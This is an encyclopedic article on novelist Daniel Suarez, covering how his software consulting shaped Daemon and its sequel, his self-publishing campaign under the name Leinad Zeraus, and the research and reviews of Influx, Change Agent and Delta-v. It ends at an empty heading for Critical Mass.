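# Daniel Suarez: from systems consultant to techno-thriller novelist

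## His software career and how it led to Daemon

Daniel Suarez (born 21 December 1964 in Somerville, New Jersey) is an American novelist and former systems consultant, an outside specialist companies hire to design, build or connect their software and databases. He writes techno-thrillers, whose plots depend on realistically detailed technology, and more recently science fiction about space. His seven novels, with dates from the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Suarez, Daniel*, are *Daemon* (2006, reissued 2009), *Freedom™* (2010), *Kill Decision* (2012), *Influx* (2014), *Change Agent* (2017), *Delta-v* (2019) and *Critical Mass* (2023). He wrote *Daemon* while still working as a consultant and drew much of its plot from that job.

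### The detour through business software

Suarez grew up in New Jersey and earned a degree in English literature at the University of Delaware, having already decided to become a novelist. He moved to Los Angeles in the late 1980s. While managing commercial real estate there, he wrote his first "enterprise code", software for a company's internal operations, he told the German magazine *Phantastisch* in Kuhr (2015), *Carsten Kuhr Interviews Daniel Suarez*. He taught himself to program, according to BookBrowse's *Daniel Suarez Biography*. He told Publishers Weekly in 2008 that he got into programming years before the dot-com boom of the late 1990s.

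Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, published shortly before *Freedom™* came out in January 2010, gives the fullest description of his software work. Suarez still had a software company then and designed database management systems for clients. He explained that he had put fiction aside because he "got very realistic at one point", and that he found a safe position as a kind of translator between programmers and executives. He told Kuhr that he had worked in teams of a dozen or more people on logic problems for large corporate clients. He says his software career lasted nearly two decades.

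Four short biographies of Suarez describe his software career, but none names a client or a system, and he names none in his interviews with Time, Publishers Weekly and Kuhr. According to the speaker biography for his *Daemon* talk at Microsoft, he built enterprise software for the defense, finance and entertainment industries. BookBrowse has nearly the same sentence, with "mission-critical" in place of "enterprise". *About the Author*, the biography on his website, describes him as a senior systems analyst to Fortune 1000 companies, while the note on the novel at the bookseller Fishpond says Fortune 500.

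That silence proves little, since consultants often sign confidentiality agreements. Suarez also had his own reason to be discreet. He told Time that he first published under a pen name partly because he did not want clients to learn he was writing about hacking while he was up to his "elbows in their network". Still, the near-identical wording suggests that the biographies share one origin, probably Suarez or his publisher, so they do not corroborate each other. His account of database work for big companies is at least detailed and consistent across several years of interviews, but the only evidence for the defense work is a single phrase.

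### How the job became a plot

Suarez traces the novel to a thought he had at work. In the Time interview, he recalled noticing that "this algorithm we're working on tells a thousand people what to do". He did not identify the algorithm, but such business software is common. For example, a program that assigns delivery routes or warehouse shifts directs people all day without their meeting whoever wrote the rules. He said it was a very short journey from there to imagining that somebody could write bots (programs that act on their own across a network), put them in the right places and do a great deal without anyone noticing.

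A second origin story appears in Johnston (2012), *Webbots and Machinic Agency*, a scholarly article on internet bots that includes a close reading of the novel. In this version, Suarez had written a program that changed the weather in computer games and offered it for download with an automatic payment system. Years later he noticed it was still depositing money in his bank account, and he began to wonder what else a person could arrange to happen after death. Johnston cites no source for the story, so it deserves less weight than the one Suarez told in his own words. Still, the two stories fit together, with the workplace algorithm accounting for the Daemon's power over people and the weather program accounting for a dead man's software that keeps running and collecting money.

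Behind both lay a worry that had nagged at Suarez for at least a couple of years. The more corporate systems he worked on, the more he and others connected and unified them, until the result looked to him like a "vast monoculture". The word comes from farming, where a field planted with one crop can fail to one disease. Companies that run the same software on connected networks have a similar weakness: a flaw in one system is a flaw in all of them, and an intruder who gets into one has a route to the rest. Each company has a good reason to connect its systems, because doing so saves money, and nobody bears responsibility for how fragile the whole becomes. (He later extended the complaint from fragility to democracy, arguing that efficient systems need fewer people to run them.)

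Consultants usually raise such a concern in a white paper, a technical report for managers and policymakers. "Who's going to read that?" Suarez asked in the Time interview. He decided to make the subject interesting by writing a thriller, and worked on parts of it late at night when he needed a break from code. He began in 2002 and had 1,135 pages by early 2004. He split them into two books because he doubted that anyone could sell a thousand-page self-published novel.

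### What the Daemon does

In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts at set times or when certain events occur. Most daemons handle routine tasks such as keeping logs. The Daemon in the novel works the same way, but it consists of many small programs on machines around the world, each of which acts when its trigger occurs.

Matthew Sobol, who wrote the daemon, is a designer of online role-playing games who dies of brain cancer at 34. One of his programs scans the news for his obituary and, when it appears, sets off others. Two programmers from Sobol's company, who had worked on the code without knowing its purpose, die almost at once. One is killed by a wire that rises across the path where he rides his motorcycle, and the other is electrocuted on his way into the company's data center. Tens of millions of dollars move overseas from Sobol's bank accounts. When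 the FBI tries to search his mansion, a driverless Hummer steers toward the agents' body heat, and low-frequency sound inside the house leaves a SWAT team writhing with nausea.

The Daemon needs people for most of its later work. Sobol has hidden scripts in his games that recruit players by skill and personality. In one long sequence, a criminal hacker named Brian Gragg fights a Nazi officer in a Second World War game, and the officer leaves him an encrypted clue. The clue leads to a series of tests and finally to a video in which the dead Sobol recruits him. Another recruit, a journalist, helps shift the blame for the killings onto Pete Sebeck, the police detective investigating them. The public comes to believe that Sebeck staged the affair to make money on the stock market, a court sends him to death row, and the search for the Daemon slackens.

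Meanwhile, the Daemon spreads into corporate networks. Executives at infected companies receive a recording of Sobol, who says that business will continue as before if they leave the software alone, but that they will lose all their data if they call the authorities. Companies that accept pay a small share of their revenue. Some of that money goes to machine shops, which convert SUVs into driverless vehicles using plans they receive online.

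"At its heart the Daemon is a logic tree", Suarez told the German technology writer Frank Rieger in an interview that appears on the P2P Foundation's wiki page *Daemon*. A logic tree is a branching set of rules of the form "if this happens, do that". The Daemon begins with three goals: infect corporate networks, attract human followers, and manage those followers so that tasks get done. To manage them, it repeatedly posts a task with a reward or threat attached, then scans public news feeds to find out whether someone has completed it. If a headline matches the expected pattern, the next branch runs. Suarez said the program never understands the events it monitors. Its human members supply that understanding. As they gain rank, they also set tasks themselves, so the tree grows beyond what Sobol wrote.

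Suarez argues that real software is already dangerous, even though it isn't intelligent. In *Daemon: Bot-mediated Reality* (2008), a talk for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco, he pointed to the bots that calculate credit scores and so determine who gets a mortgage. He called them narrow AI at best, meaning software that handles one kind of task, and compared them to parasites, which don't need to be smart to do harm.

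### Freedom™ and the change of villain

The first novel presents Sobol as a mass murderer with an unexplained plan, while the second explains the plan and raises the possibility that he had a point. Suarez intended this reversal from the start. He told Time that he wanted readers to begin with "a horrible, scary villain" and then to ask what follows if other villains are leading the world to disaster and this one is not.

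*Freedom™* concentrates on the darknet, the private network that the Daemon's recruits use. Members wear glasses that lay a virtual world over the physical one, with labels floating above people and objects. Each member has a level, as in a game, and a reputation score that other members can see. The early recruits are mostly misfits and sociopaths, but millions of ordinary people join after them and turn the network to other uses. In a review also carried on the P2P Foundation page, the political writer Kevin Carson describes the settlements they build, which the novel calls holons. In one, around Greeley, Iowa, farms raise cattle on prairie grass and run on wind turbines, and small workshops in the town make their tools and electronics. Carson thinks the Daemon's purpose all along was to help bring this society about. Sobol expected global capitalism to collapse and wanted something in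 place to succeed it.

A group of intelligence officials, private security firms and financiers learns that the Daemon is real and tries to seize control of it to restore the group's hold on the economy. By then, the group seems more dangerous than the software. Sebeck, whose execution the Daemon faked, must travel the country and show whether humanity deserves to be free of the Daemon. He eventually accepts the new order.

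Suarez told Kuhr that he researched part of this book by traveling around the Midwest for months in 2008, just after the economic collapse, to see what people there were dealing with. Bank failures that had seemed outlandish when he first wrote them had now happened in the crash, so he moved the story further into the future. Some of the ideas came from outside his own career. Carson noticed that the acknowledgements in *Daemon* thank John Robb, a military theorist who writes about self-reliant communities and networked warfare, and both subjects are central to the sequel.

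Readers disagree about how far the recasting succeeds. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry describes both books as a dead programmer's long-planned revenge on the human race, which fits the opening of *Daemon* but is hard to reconcile with the farms in *Freedom™*. Other readers took the politics seriously enough to ask Suarez whether he really wanted them to do what the books describe. "This is not a how-to manual", he told Time. He agrees up to a point with the Daemon's criticism of corporate culture, but he had studied utopias at college and knew how quickly they turn into dystopias.

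### Is it realistic?

Technically knowledgeable readers mostly consider the details in *Daemon* accurate. John Walker, a co-founder of Autodesk, the company behind the design program AutoCAD, reviewed the novel on his website in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2010). He found the terminology correct and the descriptions accurate, and judged that even the speculative devices had working prototypes. He did catch one error, in which a character opens a file in AutoCAD on a Unix workstation, though AutoCAD had run only on Microsoft systems for more than a decade.

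In *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2014), a reviewer for the network security company Palo Alto Networks checked a longer passage, the break-in that Gragg performs as his entrance test. Gragg finds a wireless access point with a program called NetStumbler, captures the exchange of keys, and recovers the password by trying words from a list. He then scans the network, breaks into a Unix machine, and attacks a web server by typing database commands where the server expects ordinary input. All the tools were real, and the reviewer concluded that the sequence could have worked in 2006. The passage is better evidence of Suarez's expertise than the endorsements on the book's cover, because anyone with the tools could check it.

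Robert Conroy's review in *Library Journal*, which Fishpond reprints, was more critical. Conroy liked the first half but wrote that after it "credulity is strained beyond the breaking point". He asked whether one man, even after death, could bring the world to its knees without the population noticing, and he thought Suarez needed a more logical plot.

Like Conroy, the engineers doubt the plot. Walker pointed out that game companies test and revise an online game for a long time before opening it to the public, whereas Sobol's far more intricate scheme works the first time without a rehearsal. The Palo Alto Networks reviewer could not quite believe that Sobol foresaw every major response over three years, adding that his own browser needs regular restarts. It is implausible that the components, though each is plausible alone, would work together flawlessly. Walker and the Palo Alto Networks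 reviewer forgave this as something a thriller needs, but Conroy did not.

Suarez told Rieger that such a system would certainly make errors, but that Sobol had removed single points of failure, so a mistake might kill one thread of the program, or one follower, and leave the rest running. This explanation is reasonably convincing for the later Daemon, which has millions of members who can notice and repair faults. It is much less convincing for the opening, when the siege and the framing of Sebeck have to succeed before the Daemon has more than a few recruits. Suarez also admitted that he had written scenes in which the Daemon failed or left followers stuck in a hopeless loop. He called these scenes accurate but cut them because they slowed the story.

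### Has "about 90%" of it come true?

Twenty years on, people usually praise *Daemon* for predicting the present. *Daemon* (2026), a post by a blogger who reread both novels, says that "about 90% of it has come true". The post has no list of predictions and no method of counting. It discusses six hits: the scheduled trigger, autonomous machines, permanently connected cars, tracking people through walls by Wi-Fi, directed sound, and software that recruits people. It also concedes three misses: the single coherent system with one designer's intent behind it, the armed driverless cars, and the better society of *Freedom™*. Six out of nine is 67%, and the misses include most of what drives the plot.

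When Daemon came out, Suarez promoted it by saying he had invented very little. "The technology used in the book is real", he told Publishers Weekly in 2008, and a page on his website links to real products to support the claim. The biography on his website now says the novel "anticipated" augmented reality and autonomous vehicles, among other things. Both descriptions can be partly right, but the novel did not predict any device that was already on sale in 2006.

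Driverless vehicles are the clearest example. In October 2005, fourteen months before *Daemon* appeared, a Stanford University car won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race of about 130 miles staged by the Pentagon's research agency. Two converted Hummers from Carnegie Mellon University took second and third place. Yet the *Daemon* post calls driverless vehicles pure fiction for 2006. Suarez may deserve a little more credit than the publication date suggests, since he had his 1,135 pages by early 2004, before any entrant had finished such a course. Directed sound is older still. Joseph Pompei developed the Audio Spotlight, the loudspeaker the blogger cites, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. The blogger grants that programmers could also have written a program that wakes on a schedule and reads the news long before the book came out.

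Other items hold up better. Carnegie Mellon researchers later used ordinary Wi-Fi signals to reconstruct people's poses through walls. Glasses that overlay graphics on the world had existed in laboratories since the 1960s, but Google Glass dates from 2012. The Palo Alto Networks reviewer found it eerily similar to the darknet's eyewear.

The comparison with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, holds only in part. The blogger had set up OpenClaw, a system for running such agents, to sweep an inbox and prepare morning briefings, and rightly saw in it the Daemon's basic design of scheduled tasks that fetch information and act on it. Metavert's *Daemon (Daniel Suarez)*, another recent appreciation, stresses that the Daemon reshapes the world without becoming conscious or superintelligent. But an agent of 2026 runs on a language model, which can interpret unfamiliar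 text and work out a next step, while the Daemon can only follow branches that Sobol or his followers wrote in advance. Suarez foresaw what such software might do, but not how it would work. Reviewers objected to a plot that relies on a programmer who anticipates everything, which would be unnecessary if the software could plan for itself.

Suarez's best claim to foresight is his depiction of software that hires people for physical tasks. Amazon's Mechanical Turk had let programs post paid jobs since November 2005, but people did those jobs on a computer. In the novel, the Daemon recruits workers, sends them out to do jobs, pays them, and gives them only the information they need. According to the *Daemon* post, a site called RentAHuman.ai opened in January 2026, where AI agents post jobs and people carry them out for digital currency. More than 40,000 people registered within days. The site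 arranges work much as the Daemon does, but its workers sign up freely and are not killed for quitting. This prediction is also the closest to Suarez's own job. By his own account, he was already helping to build software that directed the work of a thousand people, and in the novel the software also chooses the people.

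## Self-publishing Daemon as Leinad Zeraus

The technical detail that engineers later praised in *Daemon* made the book hard to sell. Suarez told *Time* that he spent about a year looking for a literary agent. He approached dozens, and three read the manuscript. One thought it was too long, and the other two too complex. Suarez told Kuhr in 2015 that agents had repeatedly called the book "too technical" to be of general interest.

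The agents had a point, since even JR Peck, who gave *Daemon* ten out of ten in a review for the technology news site Slashdot, warned that readers without a technical background might find it confusing. But the agents underestimated the technical audience, which turned out to be large and easy to reach online. Their complaint about length may refer to the undivided manuscript, since Suarez split it with self-publishing in mind, presumably after he had given up on agents.

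### Setting up a publisher

Suarez kept the technical detail and published the book himself. He and his wife, Michelle Sites, founded Verdugo Press in Los Angeles and brought out *Daemon* in late 2006. Amazon's Kindle did not appear until the following year, so a self-published author still had to produce and distribute a physical book. Suarez chose print on demand, in which a printer makes each copy only after someone orders it, instead of paying in advance for a traditional print run. Each copy costs more to make, but the author doesn't have to pay for or store unsold books. He used Lightning Source, which belongs to the book wholesaler Ingram, so online shops could order *Daemon* much like any other title.

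In the spring of 2008, a journalist writing about *Daemon* for *Wired* needed a copy that same day, but no bookshop in the San Francisco Bay Area had one. Suarez had to send a courier to the home of an early fan, the blogger Rick Klau, who tells the story in *Daemon is about to be a bestseller* (2009).

Suarez told Publishers Weekly that he and his wife "crafted a viral campaign focused on influential bloggers and tech experts" to find readers. In autumn 2006 they began approaching bloggers whose writing he had used in his research. These bloggers already cared about the book's subjects and wrote for others who did. He especially wanted to reach IT workers and game developers. According to *Cover to Cover #347A* (Brooks, 2009), the notes to a podcast interview with Suarez, Sites led the online marketing.

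The campaign started slowly, with sales of at most 50 copies a month. The novelist Hugh Howey similarly mentions a "few dozen copies a month" in his enthusiastic *Book Review*.

### Why Leinad Zeraus?

The cover of the Verdugo Press edition credited the novel to Leinad Zeraus, "Daniel Suarez" spelled backwards. Suarez has given different reasons for the pseudonym. In October 2008, he told Publishers Weekly that he had chosen it mainly for its "Google search potential". The web had hundreds of Daniel Suarezes, but under the reversed name he could "own" the first ten pages of results. This was an advantage because most people who heard about the book had to find it online.

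A little over a year later, he told Time he had wanted to hide the book from his clients. He also wanted to keep his two working lives separate, which is nearly the same reason.

The name was a weak disguise. Klau wondered in his review whether it was a pseudonym, and the first reader to comment worked out the real name. The author's note, which the technology investor Joi Ito quoted in a February 2008 post about *Daemon*, gave further clues by describing Zeraus as an independent systems consultant and listing the same industries as Suarez's later biographies. Still, a client who only searched for Suarez by name would probably not have found the novel.

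Both reasons are believable. The worry about clients explains why he used a pseudonym, but only the search results explain why he chose such a strange one. The strangeness had a small drawback, since people kept misspelling the name. The Long Now Foundation's page for his *Daemon* talk has "Leinad Zaurus", and io9's *Man Versus Killer Machine In Daemon*, a news item about the film rights, has "Lrienad Zeraus".

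### The readers who passed it on

In early 2007, a "marketing person" at Verdugo Press, possibly Sites herself, emailed Klau to offer him a free copy of *Daemon*. Klau was working at FeedBurner, which distributed blog posts to subscribers. He had never heard of the author or the publisher, and he wrote in his review that April that he had expected the book to be "so-so at best", but he compared finishing it to seeing *The Matrix* on opening day. He read the last pages on a flight home from vacation and told his companion that he needed to make the author famous.

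Klau began emailing with Suarez and recommending the book to people he knew. One of them, Eric Olson, got copies to give away at Tech Cocktail, a technology networking event. Matt Cutts, a Google engineer with a popular blog, liked the novel, and some of his readers bought it and told their friends. John Robb, the military theorist, introduced Suarez to more people. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, provided a quotation for the book's publicity. After Google bought FeedBurner, Klau shared the novel with his new colleagues, and he knew of several dozen who read it, including one who bought a copy for everyone in her department.

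A copy eventually reached Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, who contacted Suarez directly. In early 2008, Brand emailed Ito to ask whether he still played the online game World of Warcraft and whether he had read *Daemon*. Ito ordered it from Amazon, was reading it a few days later, and called it one of the most inspiring books he had read in a long time. Brand also introduced Suarez to his business partner, the futurist Peter Schwartz, who soon began recommending the novel too. *What a Bunch of Bots Might Do* (2009) is a review by a blogger who read the first printing on Schwartz's advice.

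By March 2008, Verdugo Press had shipped more than 1,200 copies, or about 75 a month since publication. This was an improvement on the early sales but still very few for a novel. The book stood out because of who had read it. *Wired* published its article in April, and after that, Suarez told Publishers Weekly, "sales took off, and mainstream publishers came calling".

According to Klau, Schwartz had introduced Suarez to people at Dutton, an imprint of Penguin, a step that Suarez leaves out of his account. Klau had assumed that Brand was responsible until he met Schwartz at a Google event on the day Suarez signed the contract, around June 2008. The two accounts are compatible, since editors could have seen the article and also heard from Schwartz. But a new author would draw different lessons from them, because anyone can try to interest a journalist, while few people have a friend of a friend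 at a large publisher.

Dutton published the hardcover under Suarez's real name on 8 January 2009. A few days earlier, he had written to Jyri Engeström, another early supporter, who quotes the email in *Prepare for the Daemon* (2009). Suarez credited "grassroots support from early adopters" with proving to New York publishers that the book had an audience. He added that it would be at the front of every Barnes & Noble and Borders store in the United States, and that translators were working on versions in ten languages. *USA Today* ran an article, and *Publishers Weekly* gave the novel a starred review.

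Suarez told Kuhr that the novel made the New York Times bestseller list in 2009. Penguin Random House (2009) advertises it as a "New York Times bestselling debut", but neither gives its position on the list. The bestseller was the Dutton edition, which had a large publisher's distribution and publicity. Suarez's self-published edition sold modestly, so calling *Daemon* a self-published bestseller, as people sometimes do, confuses the two editions.

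### The film that nobody made

Walter Parkes was already negotiating for the film rights when Suarez signed with Dutton. Parkes had co-written *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, and Schwartz had consulted on it. Klau met Schwartz at a Google screening for the film's 25th anniversary. Parkes was there too and was happy to talk about his favorite moments in *Daemon*. Klau doesn't explain how Parkes came across the novel, but Schwartz may well have told him about it.

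In January 2009, Slice of SciFi's *“Daemon” Optioned* (2009) relayed a Reuters report that Parkes and Laurie MacDonald would produce the film for Paramount Pictures. They had optioned the book, which means they had paid for the right to develop it for the screen within a limited time. In his email to Engeström, Suarez says the deal was with DreamWorks, probably because the two producers ran their company from there. In May, according to Slice of SciFi's *Screenwriters For “Daemon” Announced* (2009), Paramount hired Parkes and David DiGilio to write the script.

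The project never got past development, as is common with options. The rights probably reverted to Suarez in December 2012, although he told Kuhr in May 2015 that they had come back to him "recently". By then he was trying to have *Daemon* and *Freedom™* adapted for television.

### Could someone else do it?

Suarez described his success to Publishers Weekly as planned, but in the Time interview he described it as a surprise. He said he had published the book because he knew some friends who might like it, that people "just started" passing it around, and that he could hardly believe how things had turned out.

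Klau's review is the best evidence that a plan existed, because he wrote it in April 2007, long before there was a success to explain. He did not know Suarez and read the book only because Verdugo Press wrote to him. He then spent more than a year promoting it on his own initiative, which the couple could not have planned, though they were good at keeping such people involved. Henrik Ahlén, who commented on Engeström's post, had heard about *Daemon* from Engeström at a conference and mentioned it on Jaiku, a small social network. Sites noticed and recruited Ahlén as an "ambassador" for the book. He gave a copy to another reader, who was delighted to receive fairly personal emails from Suarez.

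A programmer who blogs as CKL called *Daemon* half-baked in *The Stigma of Self-Publishing, Part 1* (2009), and recommended the novelist J. Steven York's critical analysis of its success. CKL preferred two novels on similar subjects, Charles Stross's *Halting State* and Cory Doctorow's *Little Brother*, partly because professional editors had worked on them. When a reader wondered why there was so much fuss about an "OK airplane book", CKL attributed it to "The Dentist Effect", the idea that dentists will love any story with a dentist in it, good or bad, because there are so few.

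This is unfair to the book, since Klau and Peck praised the storytelling as well as the technology. But it helps explain how the news spread. Programmers were pleased to find a thriller that got their work right, and in 2007 they also wrote many of the most influential blogs. A novel that appealed to a profession without bloggers like Matt Cutts would have had a harder time.

Victoria Strauss's and other publishing professionals' warnings about such stories usually concern hidden advantages.

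Strauss co-founded the blog Writer Beware, whose *Lessons for Self-Publishers* makes the point that a self-publishing success usually involves some special circumstance. The blog's *Articles on Self-Publishing* gives the example of Lisa Genova, whose self-published novel *Still Alice* won her a major publishing deal. Press coverage tended to omit that she had hired a public relations firm. Neither post is about *Daemon*, but the point applies to it. Suarez's advantage was a small group of enthusiasts who already knew one another, so once the book was popular with a few of them, it was likely to reach the rest. Robb, for instance, had got Klau into blogging, and Brand and Schwartz were in business together.

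Suarez was optimistic about other writers' chances. *New voices new techniques* (2019), a blog post that doesn't give the original source, quotes him calling print on demand "the new farm system for new voices in fiction". Baseball clubs develop young players in a farm system of minor-league teams, so the comparison suggests that the aim is still to move up to a big publisher. He was more cautious with Kuhr, saying that publishing a book had become easier than ever but that "rising above the din" was a problem. He estimated that about three quarters of the work remains when the manuscript is finished.

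Other authors can do as Suarez did and print to order, choose a name that is easy to search for, write to people who already care about the subject, and answer those who reply. His timing is harder to copy. Klau wrote in 2007 that he had received only "a handful" of such offers in the past few years, so an email from an unknown publisher could still get his attention. Howey later had a self-published hit with *Wool* (2011), but he sold it mainly as a cheap e-book on Amazon, which Suarez could not have done in 2006.

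## Researching and writing Influx, Change Agent, Delta-v and Critical Mass

After *Daemon* became a bestseller, Suarez began writing novels full-time and moved away from corporate software as a subject. *Kill Decision* (2012) is about drones that choose their own targets, and the four novels after it deal with gravity, genetics and mining in space. He had a degree in English and a career in databases, so he had to learn each field before writing about it.

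Suarez told Kuhr in 2015 that a novel took him just over a year, with about three months of research, four of working out the characters and story structure, and five of writing. He began with "HUGE amounts of Internet research" and then, depending on the subject, traveled or looked for specialists to interview. He found it tempting to keep researching, but said he had learned when to stop. He started writing without hesitation because he expected to throw away the first chapter, which he compared to a scaffold he climbed to reach the rest of the book.

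This timetable resembles that of a software project, in which consultants study a client's business and design the system before anyone writes code. Suarez doesn't make the comparison himself, and plenty of novelists without a technical background also research and outline. His interviews are a more distinctive link to his old job, where he translated between programmers and executives by questioning experts until he could explain their work to outsiders, as he now does with physicists and astronauts.

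### The gravity mirror

The best-documented example of his research is the gravity mirror at the center of *Influx* (2014), a device that reflects gravity as a mirror reflects light. Suarez told Publishers Weekly that this was the hardest part of the book to write. For *Daemon* he could use existing products, but nobody knows how to build a gravity mirror or whether one is possible.

Gravity is harder to redirect than light. A metal mirror works because light pushes the electric charges in the metal back and forth, and the moving charges send out their own wave, which we see as the reflection. Electric charge can be positive or negative, so a material can also rearrange its charges to cancel an electric field. No known material can block or redirect gravity, because mass, as far as anyone knows, comes in only one kind and always attracts.

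Suarez started by reading widely about current models of gravitation, which led him to string theory. In string theory, particles are tiny vibrating strings, and the mathematics works only if space has more dimensions than the three we can see. He then moved on to brane cosmology, in which the visible universe is a three-dimensional membrane, or "brane", inside a larger space. Matter and light can't leave the membrane, but gravity moves through all the dimensions. Physicists like the idea partly because it might explain why gravity is so weak that a fridge magnet can hold up a paper clip against the pull of the whole Earth. Most of gravity's strength would spread into dimensions we can't see.

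This gave Suarez a respectable theory in which gravity behaves differently from every other force. He then spent several hours with a couple of NASA physicists looking for "a gray area in current theories of gravitation" where he could place the mirror. He didn't tell Publishers Weekly exactly which one they settled on. In the novel, the inventor uses exotic states of particles to produce the effect.

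Suarez said his goal was an invention "so convincing that even an expert can enjoy it". An invention can meet that standard without being probable. No experiment has found extra dimensions, so a device that depends on them is hard to refute, but there is no evidence for it either.

### *Influx*

The inventor, Jon Grady, is a self-taught researcher without a university post. Soon after his team gets the mirror to work, an anti-technology terrorist named Richard Cotton captures them and sets off explosives. Grady survives as a captive of the Federal Bureau of Technology Control, a secret agency left over from the Cold War. The Bureau confiscates inventions that might upset society, including cold fusion and artificial intelligence, and uses them itself. When Grady refuses to work for it, the Bureau sends him to Hibernity, its prison for uncooperative scientists. He escapes and sets out to destroy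 the agency.

Suarez told Publishers Weekly that he doesn't believe any such bureau exists. He invented it in reaction to growing government secrecy, and thought readers would enjoy an excuse for the lack of flying cars. He also told Kuhr that the missing inventions were a tongue-in-cheek attack on what passes for innovation, by which he meant software services that insert themselves into an existing industry so that their founders can cash out.

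The reviews were mostly good. *Publishers Weekly* wrote that Suarez "once again mixes science and fiction perfectly". *Kirkus Reviews* called *Influx* "fun tech-fiction wrapped in black helicopter conspiracy". Its reviewer found the vocabulary heavy but the story easy to follow, and complained of stock characters and a plot hole. *Booklist*, in a starred review that Suarez quotes on his website, found the characters vivid. Andrew Liptak, writing for *Gizmodo*, had expected the blockbuster logic to annoy him, but decided that Hugo Gernsback, who founded the first science fiction magazine in 1926, would write this way if he were alive today.

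Scientific American's *Daniel Suarez's Influx Is Super Fluxing Bitchin'!*, a post on the magazine's former blog network, ranked Suarez above Michael Crichton, saying that he deals with problems in neuroscience that Crichton skipped to keep the story moving. This praise is useful because it is specific, but it concerns the brain rather than the physics, which had taken Suarez the most effort.

### *Change Agent*

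*Change Agent* (2017) is set in 2045 and extrapolates from CRISPR, a gene-editing method in which a strand of RNA guides an enzyme to cut a matching stretch of DNA, and the cell's repair of the cut alters the gene. In the novel, doctors routinely use CRISPR on embryos to prevent inherited diseases, and criminal laboratories sell parents illegal improvements such as higher intelligence. Kenneth Durand, who works for Interpol in Singapore, tracks down these laboratories. Agents of a crime boss named Marcus Wyckes inject Durand with a substance that rewrites his DNA, and he wakes from a coma as Wyckes's double. Wyckes had meant Durand to die in that body so that the police would stop looking for Wyckes. Durand has to reach a black-market geneticist in Malaysia while the police and the gang hunt him.

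Suarez told Kirkus Reviews for a 2017 profile that he tries to use "very realistic technologies that are just over the horizon". That fairly describes the embryo clinics in *Change Agent*, since an embryo begins as a single cell and every later cell copies its DNA. It doesn't fit the novel's main plot device, which is changing an adult's appearance by editing his genes. An adult body has tens of trillions of cells, and new genes would not by themselves rebuild a fully grown face.

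Less is known about the research for *Change Agent* than for *Influx*. In *My review of Change Agent*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2017) noted that Suarez cites *Regenesis*, a book by the Harvard geneticist George Church, and thought Church's work had clearly inspired the novel. In the Kirkus profile, Suarez says he moved the biotechnology industry from Silicon Valley to Southeast Asia to warn that companies will leave the United States if it turns against science. He also says he wanted to avoid using Asia as an exotic backdrop.

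The genetics in *Change Agent* was new to Suarez, but he gave Durand a job he understood, mining data and using algorithms to find illegal laboratories. The novel also describes in great detail how people in 2045 pay for things, prove their identity to computers and read their displays, and this detail irritated its harshest critic.

In a review for the technology site The Verge, *Change Agent is a terrible book that will make a great movie*, Adi Robertson wrote that she would touch the novel again only "under threat of bodily harm". Her main complaint was that Suarez repeatedly stops the action to prove he has done his research. She found the many small things characters do on their "LFP glasses" as irritating as a present-day novel that adds "with a smartphone" to every message. She thought long explanations were worthwhile when the subject is hard to imagine or matters to the theme, but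 that payment processing meets neither condition. She also criticized the prose as thin and repetitive. In one scene, a character quakes in terror while naming a villain, and a paragraph later the narrator explains that "the man was greatly feared".

Robertson did like parts of the book. She found the last third chilling, particularly the children the laboratories had altered, and singled out a lonely killer whose genes are hostile to human life. Her headline reflected her view that a good actor could do a lot with him and that a good screenwriter could make more of the book's questions about identity.

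The trade magazines disagreed with her. Kirkus Reviews (2017) called *Change Agent* Suarez's "most entertaining high-tech thriller yet" and enjoyed details such as the tattoos that appear on Durand's arm when he is angry. Publishers Weekly's *Change Agent* (2017) judged the novel "outstanding" and thought the depth of its world and the clarity of its scientific explanations rivaled anything by Crichton.

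All three reviewers liked the ideas, so they disagree mainly about how much the detail hurts the book. Robertson has the stronger case on the prose because she gives examples, while the two trade reviews are a paragraph each and hardly discuss it. The case on pace is less clear. The Bookbag's *Change Agent by Daniel Suarez*, another critical review, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the book contains an excellent science fiction novel but Suarez "drowns it in action". Both critics may have noticed the same fault, that the book alternates between explanations and chases instead of combining them. *Daemon* mostly combined them, because the software Suarez was explaining was also the threat to people's lives.

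### *Delta-v*

Suarez researched his next two novels for far longer than his usual three months. In an award acceptance speech, *How SF offers a critical forum to imagine new ideas and futures* (2024), he said he spent a decade meeting scientists, astronauts, investors, space entrepreneurs and government officials to find out what people could do in deep space with existing technology. He must have started around the time *Influx* came out and continued while he wrote *Change Agent*.

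The title of *Delta-v* (2019) is the engineers' term for a change in velocity, which they use to measure how demanding a journey is for a rocket. Getting from the ground to a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometers per second of delta-v, including losses to gravity and air resistance. A rocket has to carry the fuel it will burn later, so the amount of fuel rises steeply with the delta-v. The rocket equation gives the relationship:

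Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

Here vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass of the rocket with fuel, and m₁ is its mass without it. If the exhaust leaves at 4 kilometers per second, a single-stage rocket must weigh more than ten times as much at launch as when it reaches orbit, so about 90% of its launch mass is fuel. A small asteroid has almost no gravity, so material mined there avoids the climb from Earth to orbit, the part of the trip that takes the most fuel. This is the main technical argument for an economy in space that supplies itself.

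In *Delta-v*, the billionaire Nathan Joyce invites James Tighe, a cave diver, to his private island in 2032. Tighe competes with mountaineers, former soldiers and other adventurers for a place on the first mission to mine an asteroid. The target is Ryugu, a real asteroid that the Japanese probe Hayabusa2 reached in June 2018, ten months before the book came out. Both the flight and Joyce's finances are precarious, and he breaks laws and hides crucial facts from the crew to keep the project going.

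Joyce sends people because they can solve problems on the spot that nobody programmed a machine to handle. His approach is almost the reverse of Sobol's in *Daemon* and much easier to believe.

Reviews of *Delta-v* excerpted on the site Book Marks varied widely. The *Wall Street Journal* found the novel "hugely impressive" and was excited by its sense of what people could achieve in space. Another critic thought that "very little in *Delta-v* should work", citing its predictable mission and mannequin-like hero, but still enjoyed it as a silly and effective thriller. Kirkus Reviews called it "a cut above most tech novels" and credited the detail with making the future believable. Publishers Weekly considered it uneven, with long descriptions that slowed the action without deepening the characters, though a different critic on the Book Marks page found less science than in Suarez's earlier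 books.

### *Critical Mass*

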